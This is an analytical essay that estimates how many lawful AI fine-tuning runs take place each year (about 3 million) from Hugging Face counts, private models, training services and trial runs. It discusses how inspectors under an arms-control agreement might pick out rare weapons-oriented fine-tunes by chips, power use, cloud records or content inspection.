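# How many legitimate fine-tuning runs there are, and what that means for monitoring them

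## What a fine-tuning run is and what a monitor can see of it

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model. The first stage, pre-training, makes a general model. A developer passes enormous amounts of text through a neural network and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output, until the network predicts the text well. For the most advanced models, this takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights and trains them a little further on a small set of examples from one job. *P-RAG* (2026), a paper on biomedical question answering, traces this two-step method to about 2018, when the early language models BERT and GPT showed how much it could improve results.

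Pretraining is the most expensive step, so many people can afford to fine-tune an existing model, and nearly all of them do so for harmless purposes. But fine-tuning can also turn a general model into a tool for weapons work. If states agreed to ban that use of civilian models, their inspectors would have to find a few prohibited runs among perhaps millions of lawful ones, many of which involve data that the owner is not allowed to show to outsiders. Could the inspectors rule out most of the lawful runs without reading their contents?

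One ordinary, lawful case comes from the Cantonal Hospital Aarau, a 500-bed Swiss hospital where doctors write a discharge note for every patient who leaves. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (Burn, Zwick and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning Mixtral 8x7B, an open model (one whose weights anyone can download), on the hospital's own records. The team tuned it separately for three kinds of admission: planned chemotherapy (1,028 training cases), acute coronary syndrome (1,920) and acute lower back pain (1,494). Nine physicians rated the tuned model's notes above those of two larger models that had only four sample notes to imitate. The work was done on the hospital's own machines, to comply with data protection rules, and almost everything a monitor might want to know about these runs stayed inside the hospital. The team published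 its notebooks and prompts, but listed no model weights among the things it shared.

### Kinds of fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. It is the oldest method and needs the most memory, because the chips must hold all the weights and the extra values used to update each one. As models grew, researchers looked for ways to train fewer parameters. Prefix tuning, for example, leaves the weights unchanged and trains a few extra vectors that go into each layer of the network.

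The most common way to fine-tune a model with fewer resources is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced in 2021. It trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original model stays frozen. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, with $W' = W + BA$, where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 16$, a common choice, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 131,000, or 0.8 percent as many. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), LoRA training of an 8-billion-parameter model on more than 40,000 patient records changed under 1 percent of its parameters. The resulting files are also small. *MedCOD* (2025), a study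 of medical translation, puts a LoRA weight file at a few hundred megabytes, whereas the full weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format.

A monitor cannot assume that serious users will want full fine-tuning, which takes more compute than LoRA. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (Zhang, Guo and Gong, 2026) compared the methods on hospital triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, chose the right triage level 48 percent of the time before tuning, 66 percent after LoRA and 65 percent after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning was clearly better than LoRA only on the smallest models.

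In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces its own attempts at a task, and a program or a second model scores them. Training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to write out correct answers, so the training data may be little more than a list of tasks and a scoring rule. The chips also spend much of their time generating text, as they do when a finished model is in everyday use, so an outside monitor has a harder time recognising the run as training.

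### Runs, jobs, saved models and published models

People use "a fine-tune" to mean at least four different things, and some are far more numerous than others.

A fine-tuning run is one execution of further training on an already trained model, whether or not anyone keeps the result. Zhang and colleagues tuned eight models by three methods and repeated each combination with five random seeds (starting points for the random choices made during training). That makes at least 120 runs, and more if they trained separately for each clinical task. They did all of this on one server with four graphics processors, and the public output was a paper.

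A job is what a customer books or submits to a cluster, and it can hold any number of runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how companies that rent out computing power could help regulators, notes that the same rented chips can serve a single training run, several small ones, or the operation of a finished model. The booking looks the same in each case. A prohibited run could sit in a job alongside a hundred lawful ones, and a monitor that could see only the booking would have to clear or question all of them together.

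A single run can leave behind many saved models, or checkpoints. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), a project on clinical notes, the software saved a copy of the model every 100 steps, and the team used whichever copy did best on held-out examples. The stated settings (9,250 training examples, three passes through them, 32 examples per step) imply a run of about 870 steps, which would have produced eight or nine saved models, of which the team used one.

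Published models are the ones people can count, because they appear on public websites, but they are a poor guide to how many runs take place. The Aarau hospital carried out at least three runs and listed no published weights. Some derivative models, meaning published models made from another model, involve no training because their makers merged two existing models or compressed one so that it needs less memory. A rule requiring people to register what they publish would miss most runs and cover some models made without any training.

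### What an outside monitor could observe

The possible observations run from the remote and impersonal to the contents of somebody's files.

The most remote sign of a fine-tuning run that a monitor can see is that the chips exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellite images reliably reveal data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because cooling equipment on that scale looks out of place on a building that size. A hundred such chips fit into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Paper trails reveal more than satellite images. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But these figures concern specialised AI chips, and much fine-tuning uses less specialised hardware or very few chips. *Towards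 Multidisciplinary Summarization of Hospital Stays* (2026) describes adapting a 70-billion-parameter model on four A100s, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, by storing the frozen weights in a compressed 4-bit form. *An Edge–Cloud Collaborative ECG-Assisted Diagnostic System Leveraging Cross-Lead Knowledge Distillation* describes adapting an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA and running it on one consumer graphics card. A map of large data centres is therefore useful for policing the training of frontier models, but it misses a good part of fine-tuning.

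A monitor can also measure a facility's power draw, which rises and falls with the repeated steps of training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used this pattern to detect training in simulated readings from a site whose operator claimed to be doing only inference, the everyday running of finished models. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cautions that power draw alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. More direct evidence comes from telemetry, the readings that a chip reports about itself, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. H100s already count their own operations and the data moving between them, although Nvidia built those counters for debugging, not to withstand a dishonest owner.

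A company that rents out chips routinely knows how long a job lasts, how many chips it uses and who pays for it. *Governing Through the Cloud* used interviews with providers and their privacy policies to work out what data they hold. They all keep billing data, which customers find very hard to falsify. They also keep names, card details and internet addresses, which customers can fake more easily. Providers measure power and network use across a cluster to keep it running, and some record how busy each chip is. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) described it as an open problem whether such records can be used to reliably label jobs as "training", "inference" or "not AI" while respecting customers' privacy. Ansari is more optimistic and rates this sorting as usable today where customers cooperate, though it has not yet been shown to withstand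 deliberate disguise.

All of these records come from renting out chips, and Ansari notes that they do not cover chips on a user's own premises. No cloud company has a bill, a job length or a customer name for the Aarau runs. To get equivalent information, a monitor would have to ask the hospital or install equipment there.

A monitor can find out which model the chips are training in several ways, some more intrusive than others. The customer might declare it, or a website might have a record of the download. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, and those developers already know the model and hold the customer's training data. Relying on a declaration or a download record doesn't require the monitor to look at content, but identifying the model from the weights in a chip's memory does, even if software examines them and reports only the model's name.

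The last and most intrusive item is the content of the training data, together with what the finished model can do. *Governing Through the Cloud* found that providers generally cannot inspect customers' code and data, because they designed their services that way, and that they could not check properties of the data without observing it directly. It raised the hope that "confidential computing", in which protected hardware runs a check and discloses only the result, might one day change this. For now, verifying the Aarau runs by their content would require a monitor to read the case histories of several thousand patients, or have software read them. The hospital kept its work in-house to prevent outsiders from doing that.

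The important boundary for an inspection regime is between monitoring that examines a run's content and monitoring that does not. A selector is any rule for choosing which runs to review more closely. A content-blind selector works without the training data, the model's weights or its outputs. It can use only chips, power, hours, payers and the model's declared name. Content inspection means that people or software examine the data, the resulting model or its outputs. Even content-blind selection can do harm, because a list of who trained what, when and where would interest any intelligence service or business rival.

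### What makes a run weapons-oriented

Weapons-oriented adaptation is fine-tuning meant to make a model useful for designing, building, targeting or operating weapons. That intention does not always show in the data. For example, a highway agency could fine-tune an image model to find trucks in drone footage so that it can count traffic, and an artillery unit could do the same to choose targets. Their fine-tuning runs might use identical training examples, base models, chips and hours. A model that learns to predict which molecules are toxic could likewise help a drug company avoid those molecules or a chemical weapons programme find them.

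The wording of an agreement therefore determines which fine-tuning runs it prohibits. The broadest option, a ban on "military" adaptation, would cover far more than weapons. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) discuss non-binding guidelines that the United States drew up and dozens of states endorsed. They explain that "military AI capabilities" in the guidelines includes payroll, accounting and recruitment systems as well as weapons. *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, likewise covers logistics, training and organisational support. An army that fine-tuned a chatbot to answer questions about pensions would breach a ban on military adaptation but not a ban on weapons-oriented adaptation.

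A narrower option is to define the offence by the training data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, sketch a hypothetical limit on models specialised for military purposes and suggest that negotiators could express it as a limit on training with weapons data. They add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. This is a serious caveat, because the verification methods they describe are for projects that use thousands of chips over several months, and an ordinary fine-tuning run is far smaller.

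Other rules depend on who the customer is and what the supplier knows. The *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025), from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, warns that supplying advanced chips to a cloud company may require a licence if the supplier knows that the company will use them to train AI models for parties headquartered in China or certain other countries, and that the models are for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same run on the same chips for a different customer would need no licence under that rule. An arms-control agreement could make a similar distinction by letting declared military laboratories train their own models while forbidding everyone to convert civilian models to military use.

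*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that international oversight of military AI requires precise definitions of capabilities. For fine-tuning, the definition also determines what evidence could prove a breach. If the offence is training on weapons data, someone eventually has to examine the data. If it depends on who the customer is, identity records may be enough without the data. If it depends on purpose, even reading all the data can fail to reveal the purpose, as it would with the trucks, and inspectors would have to ask about the customer and the contract.

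Content-blind selectors only have to reduce the number of runs that need closer inspection, without proving a breach. This limits how many lawful users are subjected to the costly and intrusive methods. Any rule that removes lawful runs from consideration will probably remove some prohibited ones too, so its value depends on how many lawful runs it removes for each prohibited one.

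## Counting legitimate fine-tuning runs

Nobody keeps a register of fine-tuning runs. The closest substitute is the public catalogue of Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, but most runs don't appear there. An estimate has to start from the models that people publish, add those that they keep private or train through a paid service, and allow for discarded trial runs. The count of new public models is fairly reliable, but the number of discarded trials is close to a guess and affects the total most. Middling assumptions give about 3 million legitimate runs a year, while extreme but defensible ones give totals as low as half a million or as high as 30 million.

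### New models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face began in 2016 as a chatbot company. It now hosts models, datasets and small demonstration apps called Spaces, each in its own repository (an online folder with a page describing what is in it). theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* relays the main figures from the company's summer report: 2.43 million public model repositories in January 2026 and 2.96 million seven months later. Seven months from 1 January make 212 days, so the average was

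$$\frac{2{,}960{,}000-2{,}430{,}000}{212}=2{,}500\ \text{new models a day,}$$

or about 910,000 a year.

The pace since then has been similar or slightly faster. The counter on Hugging Face's *Models* page stood at 3,192,960 on 28 October 2026, about 233,000 above the summer figure. That is 2,600 a day if the summer figure dates from 31 July, or 3,100 if it dates from 14 August, when the report came out according to Fortune (2026).

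These are net figures, and people also delete models. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the company's autumn report, says that users created about 2 million repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of 2026. Over roughly the same period the public totals rose by only about 1.55 million (760,000 models, 290,000 datasets and 500,000 Spaces). Users may have deleted the other 450,000 or kept them private. If models make up the same share of all new repositories as of the public growth, about 49 percent, then

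$$2{,}000{,}000\times 0.49\times\tfrac{12}{10}\approx 1{,}180{,}000\ \text{new models a year.}$$

One million new public models a year is a fair central estimate, with a low case of 0.9 million and a high case of 1.2 million.

### How many of them come from fine-tuning

Besides fine-tunes, the new repositories include models pre-trained from scratch, merged models and compressed copies. For example, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced 146 derivative models to IBM's Granite 3.1. Eighteen of them were made directly from IBM's release, and of those, five were fine-tunes and thirteen were compressed copies.

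Their study covered all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. Uploaders can record which model they started from and how they changed it, and the researchers found 191,072 recorded fine-tuning links, equal to about 10 percent of the number of models. Their licence analysis uses a larger set of 320,065 links between a model and its parent, presumably because it also includes adapters and compressed copies, but that is still equal to only 17 percent of the number of models.

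Both percentages are lower bounds, because many uploaders record nothing. A third of the models had no model card, the page where a developer describes a model, and missing cards were far more common among models with no recorded relatives. The records also get worse in later generations. A derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and some lineages run to nearly 40 generations.

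Counting compressed copies as derivatives, by contrast, overstates the number of fine-tuning runs. Constellation Research quotes the summer report's count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models and the most popular base for other people's work. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) adds that 28,531 repositories held Qwen models converted to GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. That is 19 percent of the derivatives, and GGUF is only one of several such formats.

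The share of compressed copies among new uploads is probably higher still. As theCUBE Research reports, repositories declaring GGUF support grew by 464 percent in the first seven months of 2026. Those associated with Transformers and PEFT, two software libraries that people use to train models and adapters, grew by about 16 percent. Suppose that 50,000 repositories declared GGUF in January. Growth of 464 percent would have added

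$$50{,}000\times 4.64=232{,}000,$$

or 44 percent of that period's 530,000 new models. The starting number could not have been much above 114,000, since GGUF would then account for more than all the growth (unless uploaders went back and relabelled old repositories).

Excluding every compressed copy could still leave some runs uncounted. Among the thirty models trending on Hugging Face on 28 October, at least eight had names that marked them as compressed. Four of those eight were also labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that somebody had altered the model to stop it refusing requests. People can do that by fine-tuning, although abliteration usually involves editing the weights directly. If the maker uploads only the compressed version, it may be the only public evidence of a run.

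Automatic uploads are also hard to classify, because some come from training software and others come from scripts that convert other people's models in bulk without any training. About one in seven repositories created in September 2026 came from software identifying itself as an AI agent, according to 凤凰网. Hugging Face (2026) announced in June that customers could publish models straight from their automated build systems, with no stored password. Laufer and colleagues found that about 30 percent of derivative models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", and that this wording occurred only among fine-tunes and adapters. An automatic upload with such a card is therefore good evidence that a run took place.

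A researcher could get a partial breakdown by type directly. *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) includes a table listing each model's relation to its base. Since May 2026, Hugging Face has also offered a filter that hides every declared fine-tune, adapter, merge and compressed copy. Both rely on what uploaders chose to declare, so neither can be used to count undeclared fine-tunes.

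That leaves a wide band. Recorded fine-tunes alone give 10 percent, and the true share must be well above that. It is hard to see how it could exceed 60 percent with so many compressed copies arriving. Taking 20, 40 and 60 percent as the low, central and high shares:

- low: 900,000 × 0.20 = 180,000 published models from fine-tuning a year
- central: 1,000,000 × 0.40 = 400,000
- high: 1,200,000 × 0.60 = 720,000

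Qwen's growth is a rough check on the central figure of 400,000. The summer report put it at 180 to 210 derivatives a day, or about 71,000 a year at the midpoint. Removing 19 percent for GGUF conversions leaves at most 58,000, which is 14 percent of the central figure. That seems low for the world's most popular base model. Either a great many people fine-tune without naming the parent model, as the sparse records suggest, or 400,000 is too high.

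### Models that stay private

Hugging Face also stores private models, which only their owners can see. Delangue (2026), the company's co-founder, said in May that half of the models and datasets on the platform were private and that the share was rising. When the site reached its first million public models, it already held nearly as many private ones, Delangue said, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast*.

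This would double the count, except that some private repositories hold drafts of a model that the owner later publishes, or several saved copies from the same run. Removing a quarter as duplicates reduces the 400,000 private fine-tuned models to 300,000. The low case assumes half as many private models as public ones, which gives 90,000. The high case assumes that the rising private share means new private models already outnumber new public ones, so it uses one and a half times as many, which gives 1,080,000.

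Most of these probably belong to companies. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) found that more than 30 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts, which is more than 150 firms. But an account is weak evidence of training. A firm may only download models, or it may fine-tune hundreds of them and store the results on its own servers.

Other models, like the Aarau hospital's, never reach Hugging Face. In China, developers can use ModelScope, Alibaba's rival to Hugging Face. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* contrasts Alibaba's claim of more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives with the 151,448 on Hugging Face. Models on ModelScope may explain part of that gap, and different definitions of a derivative probably explain some of it too. In the spring, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives by one method and over 200,000 when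 it included every model tagged "Qwen".

The number of fine-tuned models stored outside Hugging Face is very uncertain. The central guess is 200,000 a year, which assumes two of these models for every seven on Hugging Face, public or private. The low case is 50,000 and the high case is 1 million. The high case is plausible because organisations with the most sensitive data have the strongest reasons to keep their models in-house.

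### Training services

Other runs take place on online services that fine-tune a model for a customer. OpenAI said in April 2024 that its customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models this way. This is a running total and more than two years old, so it gives only the scale. Unlike the Hugging Face figures, it counts trained models whether or not the customer used them, so it is close to a count of runs.

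OpenAI has since been winding the service down. It closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop taking new jobs on 6 January 2027. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Thinking Machines (through Tinker) sell similar services, but comparable totals for them are scarce. Assuming 300,000 runs a year across all these services, including OpenAI's, would be consistent with OpenAI's old figure. Some of those runs produce open models that customers then store on Hugging Face or locally, so the other counts already include them. Subtracting 100,000 for that overlap leaves 200,000. The low and high cases are 50,000 and 1 million.

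Some of OpenAI's customers will surely stop fine-tuning, since a newer general model with good instructions can often do a job that once needed special training. But there are good reasons to move to open models instead. Thinking Machines built Tinker entirely on open models. 凤凰网 reports that the leading open models now trail comparable closed ones by two to five months and cost about a tenth as much in some uses. Delangue expects more companies to build their own AI instead of buying access to someone else's, although he runs a business that would profit from it.

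Whether OpenAI's customers stop fine-tuning or move the work elsewhere makes little difference to the total. If OpenAI still accounted for 100,000 runs a year and half of them ended, the world's total would fall by less than 2 percent. The effect on monitoring is larger, because OpenAI has the customer's name, the model and the data. If a customer moves the work to rented chips or its own office, there may be no single company that has all three.

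### Trial runs

People rarely get a model right the first time. They change the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the size of the adapter or the mixture of examples, and run the training again. Trying three learning rates with three adapter sizes and two versions of the data takes

$$3\times 3\times 2=18\ \text{runs}$$

to arrive at one model worth keeping. A monitor watching the chips would see all eighteen.

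The number of runs varies widely in real cases. The Aarau hospital may have needed only three runs for its three models, while Zhang and colleagues did at least 120 for their emergency-department paper.

Hobbyists are probably near the bottom of the range. Many follow a ready-made recipe, and software that automatically uploads the results publishes failures along with successes. On Hugging Face, the model with the most recorded children in 2025 was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator that people adapt to draw a particular character or style. This may take only one or two attempts. A central figure of 1.5 runs per kept model seems reasonable, with 1 as the low case and 3 as the high.

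Researchers do far more runs, because a comparison between methods is useful only if each method gets a fair trial, and because referees expect repeated runs. But the Zhang study is unusually thorough, and many academic projects train one model once or twice. The central assumption is six runs per kept model, with a low of 3 and a high of 20.

The evidence is thinnest for companies. A firm wants one model that works and doesn't need to repeat a run five times for peer review. But it can afford automatic searches over dozens of settings, and it may retrain the same model every month as new data arrive. The central case uses 3 runs per kept model, the low case 1.5 and the high case 10. None of these multipliers applies to the training services, whose figure is already a count of runs.

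### The total

The kept models still need to be divided by type of user. According to the spring report, independent developers accounted for 39 percent of all downloads in 2025, up from 17 percent before 2022. The figure comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models, which also describes the rise of intermediaries who compress, adapt and repackage other people's models. Few of their uploads become popular, so their share of repositories is likely to be higher than their share of downloads. The central case assigns half of the published fine-tunes to hobbyists and most of the private ones to companies.

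| Central case, kept models a year | Hobby | Academic | Commercial | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Public on Hugging Face | 200,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 | 400,000 |
| Private on Hugging Face | 50,000 | 20,000 | 230,000 | 300,000 |
| Stored elsewhere | 30,000 | 40,000 | 130,000 | 200,000 |
| **Total** | 280,000 | 140,000 | 480,000 | 900,000 |

Multiplying each column by its number of runs per kept model and adding the runs from training services gives the central total. The low and high cases use the same method, starting from 320,000 and 2.8 million kept models.

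| Runs a year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hobby | 110,000 × 1 = 110,000 | 280,000 × 1.5 = 420,000 | 500,000 × 3 = 1,500,000 |
| Academic | 50,000 × 3 = 150,000 | 140,000 × 6 = 840,000 | 500,000 × 20 = 10,000,000 |
| Commercial | 160,000 × 1.5 = 240,000 | 480,000 × 3 = 1,440,000 | 1,800,000 × 10 = 18,000,000 |
| Training services (commercial) | 50,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| **Total** | **550,000** | **2,900,000** | **30,500,000** |

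Three million runs a year is a reasonable round estimate, though the evidence fits 2 million or 5 million just as well. The low and high cases are less likely than they may look, because each is right only if every assumption is off in the same direction. The high case, for instance, includes 10 million academic runs, which would take more than 83,000 studies a year the size of the Zhang study.

Two rough checks suggest that the central figure of 3 million runs is at least possible. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, so this would be fewer than one run for every four users, though most users presumably only download things. There are also enough chips. If every run kept one chip busy for a full day, 3 million runs would occupy about 8,200 chips all year, or 0.04 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts. Ten times as many runs would take 0.4 percent.

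Some assumptions affect the estimate much more than others. The next table varies each assumption between its low and high values while holding the rest at their central values.

| Assumption | Total with low value | Total with high value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs per kept model | 1.6 million | 8.6 million |
| Fine-tuned models stored outside Hugging Face | 2.4 million | 5.6 million |
| Share of new Hugging Face models that come from fine-tuning | 1.9 million | 3.9 million |
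| Private models for each public one | 2.6 million | 3.8 million |
| Runs on training services | 2.8 million | 3.7 million |
| New public models on Hugging Face | 2.7 million | 3.3 million |

The Hugging Face count is the best-measured number in the estimate but affects it least, so another year of careful counting there would barely narrow the range. A survey of a few hundred companies and laboratories on how many runs they started last year, and how many models they kept, could narrow it a great deal. Cloud companies could help too, if they could tell fine-tuning apart from other work.

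In the central case, with 400,000 published fine-tunes and 2.9 million runs, about one run in seven produces a public model. If an agreement let a laboratory declare a whole series of trial runs as one project, with one purpose and one dataset, inspectors would face at most about 1.1 million cases a year instead of 3 million. But someone could hide a prohibited run in the series, just as they could in a cloud booking.

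### Whether the number is rising

Public uploads have stopped accelerating. AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025) described exponential growth up to that point. The first million models took more than 1,000 days from March 2022, and the second million took 335 days, or almost 3,000 models a day. Uploads averaged 2,500 a day in the first seven months of 2026 and between 2,600 and 3,100 a day in the following months. Qwen's derivatives passed 170,000 by the autumn report, which implies at least 150 new ones a day since the summer, about the same rate as before or a little slower.

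Releases of scientific models are growing much faster than model releases overall. Developers released about 14,800 scientific models on Hugging Face between 1 January and 20 November 2026, compared with about 6,200 in the same period of 2025. Scientific models are still under 2 percent of all new public models, but they include work in fields such as biology and chemistry, where a monitor would have most trouble telling civilian from military purposes.

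The number of runs is probably rising faster than the number of public models. The private share of Hugging Face is rising, and the closure of OpenAI's service will push some of its customers towards open models on their own hardware. AI agents could have a larger effect, because a person who would have tried three settings by hand can tell an agent to try fifty overnight and keep the best. Agents created about 6,500 Spaces a month in September 2026, up from about 3,000 in April. theCUBE Research notes that they are also starting to create datasets and launch computing jobs by themselves.

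That would raise the number of runs per kept model, which is the assumption the total is most sensitive to. If that number doubled for companies and academics while everything else stayed at the central values, the total would rise from 2.9 million to 5.2 million runs a year. This could happen without any change in the number of models on Hugging Face.

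## How rare weapons-oriented runs are and what that does to flags

Weapons-oriented runs are much harder to count than lawful ones, because the people who carry them out often have reasons to keep them secret. Published cases and military procurement records are consistent with anything from a few dozen to several thousand a year, compared with about 3 million lawful runs. Even at the top of that range, only about one run in 500 is weapons-oriented, so a selector that wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful runs will flag many more lawful runs than weapons-oriented ones.

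### Military models that are publicly known

One of the first cases to attract wide attention was ChatBIT, a Chinese model from 2024. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that six researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama to answer questions on military subjects. The researchers wanted the model to process intelligence and support operational decisions. Some of them worked for the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's military, the People's Liberation Army.

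The team used about 100,000 records of military dialogue, which is a lot for fine-tuning and about fifty times the largest training set at the Aarau hospital. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that this amount could achieve much, since developers train such models on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), but that is the scale of pre-training.

Scale AI, an American company, announced a counterpart in the same month as that report. Its *Defense Llama* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned for American national security staff, with uses such as planning operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities. Meta collaborated on it, although Meta's public terms prohibited military use and the company called the PLA's use of Llama unauthorised. The two projects fine-tuned similar models in similar ways, and Meta's permission depended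 on who the customer was.

Later projects have published more about their training. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025) describes a version of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, fine-tuned on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. EdgeRunner AI wanted a model that soldiers could run on a laptop with no network connection. The model matched or beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 on most of the team's tests, which covered infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. The team did more than 40 full fine-tuning runs.

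*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The team came from two South Korean universities and Hanwha Systems, a defence company. They used only public material, mainly American military manuals and government documents amounting to about 107 million tokens. They trained the model in four stages: further training on the documents, two rounds of training on questions and answers, and a last round that taught it to prefer better answers. A monitor watching the chips might count this as four runs or one, depending on how it defined a run.

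Other cases are smaller or vaguer. *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025) describes a French competition entry that adapted Mistral-7B to defence texts, partly with data the organisers gave contestants. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports early Pentagon deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. In China, DataExa has sold a military language model called Tianji since 2023. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, a China: Technosphere newsletter that draws on the company's own material, lists sizes from 7 billion to more than 130 billion parameters and customers in most branches of the PLA.

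The clearest links to weapons appear in research papers. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image model that would support drone navigation and targeting. A team at the Academy of Military Science ran a distilled target-recognition model in simulated operations at sea. But the review also covers a social media classifier for content moderation and a tool that summarises software code, so the total overstates the number of weapons projects.

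The definition of weapons-oriented adaptation (useful for designing, building, targeting or operating weapons) gives mixed results. The verdicts in the last column are judgements, and a treaty negotiator could dispute several of them.

| Case | Use described | Weapons-oriented? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Intelligence work, support for operational decisions | Arguable |
| Defense Llama | Planning operations, studying an adversary's vulnerabilities | Probably |
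| EdgeRunner 20B | Infantry, medical, maintenance and cyber questions | Partly |
| Salute-LLM | Questions about doctrine and defence news | Probably not |
| Image model for drones | Navigation and targeting | Yes |

Most of the best-documented projects are doubtful cases, and very little information is available about how much training the clearest case took.

### What procurement notices add

Armies also reveal their plans when they seek suppliers. The PLA posts many of its requests online. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, examines more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which would suit fine-tuning an existing model much better than building one from scratch. But the collection ranges from virtual reality to data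 storage and robotics, and the analysts found no requests for major weapons systems.

Requests do not always lead to purchases. CSET also compiled 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organisations over the same two years. Only 338 of these organisations won more than one contract, and the other 1,222 appear just once. Anyone estimating the number of military fine-tunes from a list of established arms companies would miss many of these suppliers.

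Far fewer notices name a particular language model. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of notices over six months for tools based on DeepSeek, a family of Chinese open models, on a platform that carries about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters counted fewer, about a dozen DeepSeek tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations in 2025, according to Taiwan News. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* reports that Reuters could not verify all of the several hundred tenders that Cheung's think tank, the Jamestown Foundation, had analysed. Both counts leave out notices that require a language model but don't specify which one.

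Even a notice that names a model may involve no training. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a news account of a US congressional report, mentions a July 2026 notice for a system to help write medical records and a May 2026 plan to run four families of Chinese models on an internal network for software development. The medical-records system is no more weapons-oriented than the Aarau hospital's work. An army could meet either need with an unmodified model and a good search tool. In an October 2024 notice, the PLA did want a model it could adapt for local use, though on an office network.

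Other requests are closer to weapons. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick found one for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. They also found a PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen H100 chips for modelling work with DeepSeek and Qwen. Sixteen chips is very few for an AI company, but Zhang and colleagues used only four for at least 120 runs on hospital triage.

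It is uncertain how often such projects include fine-tuning. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judges that the PLA and Chinese arms companies are probably prioritizing models fine-tuned for intelligence tasks, because general models have shortcomings in that work. The evidence comes from patents, articles and purchasing records, and Haver warns that companies selling military AI have an incentive to exaggerate what it can do.

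### Why the known cases are a lower bound

Secrecy is the most obvious reason. CSET's collections contain no classified documents, and the public papers come from researchers whose employers let them publish. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, also estimates that experiments take one to two years to appear in Chinese academic or military journals, and calls the public papers "the tip of the iceberg". On that estimate, a paper from 2026 describes work from 2024 or 2025, when fine-tuning was less common and open models were weaker.

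The evidence is also mostly about China and the United States. Chinese projects are unusually visible because the PLA advertises for commercial suppliers and American analysts read the advertisements. American companies promote their defence products. A military that does its work in-house and publishes nothing would not appear in the count, however many models it tuned.

Finally, a single known model can take many runs to produce. The EdgeRunner team needed more than 40, whereas the central assumption for commercial users is three.

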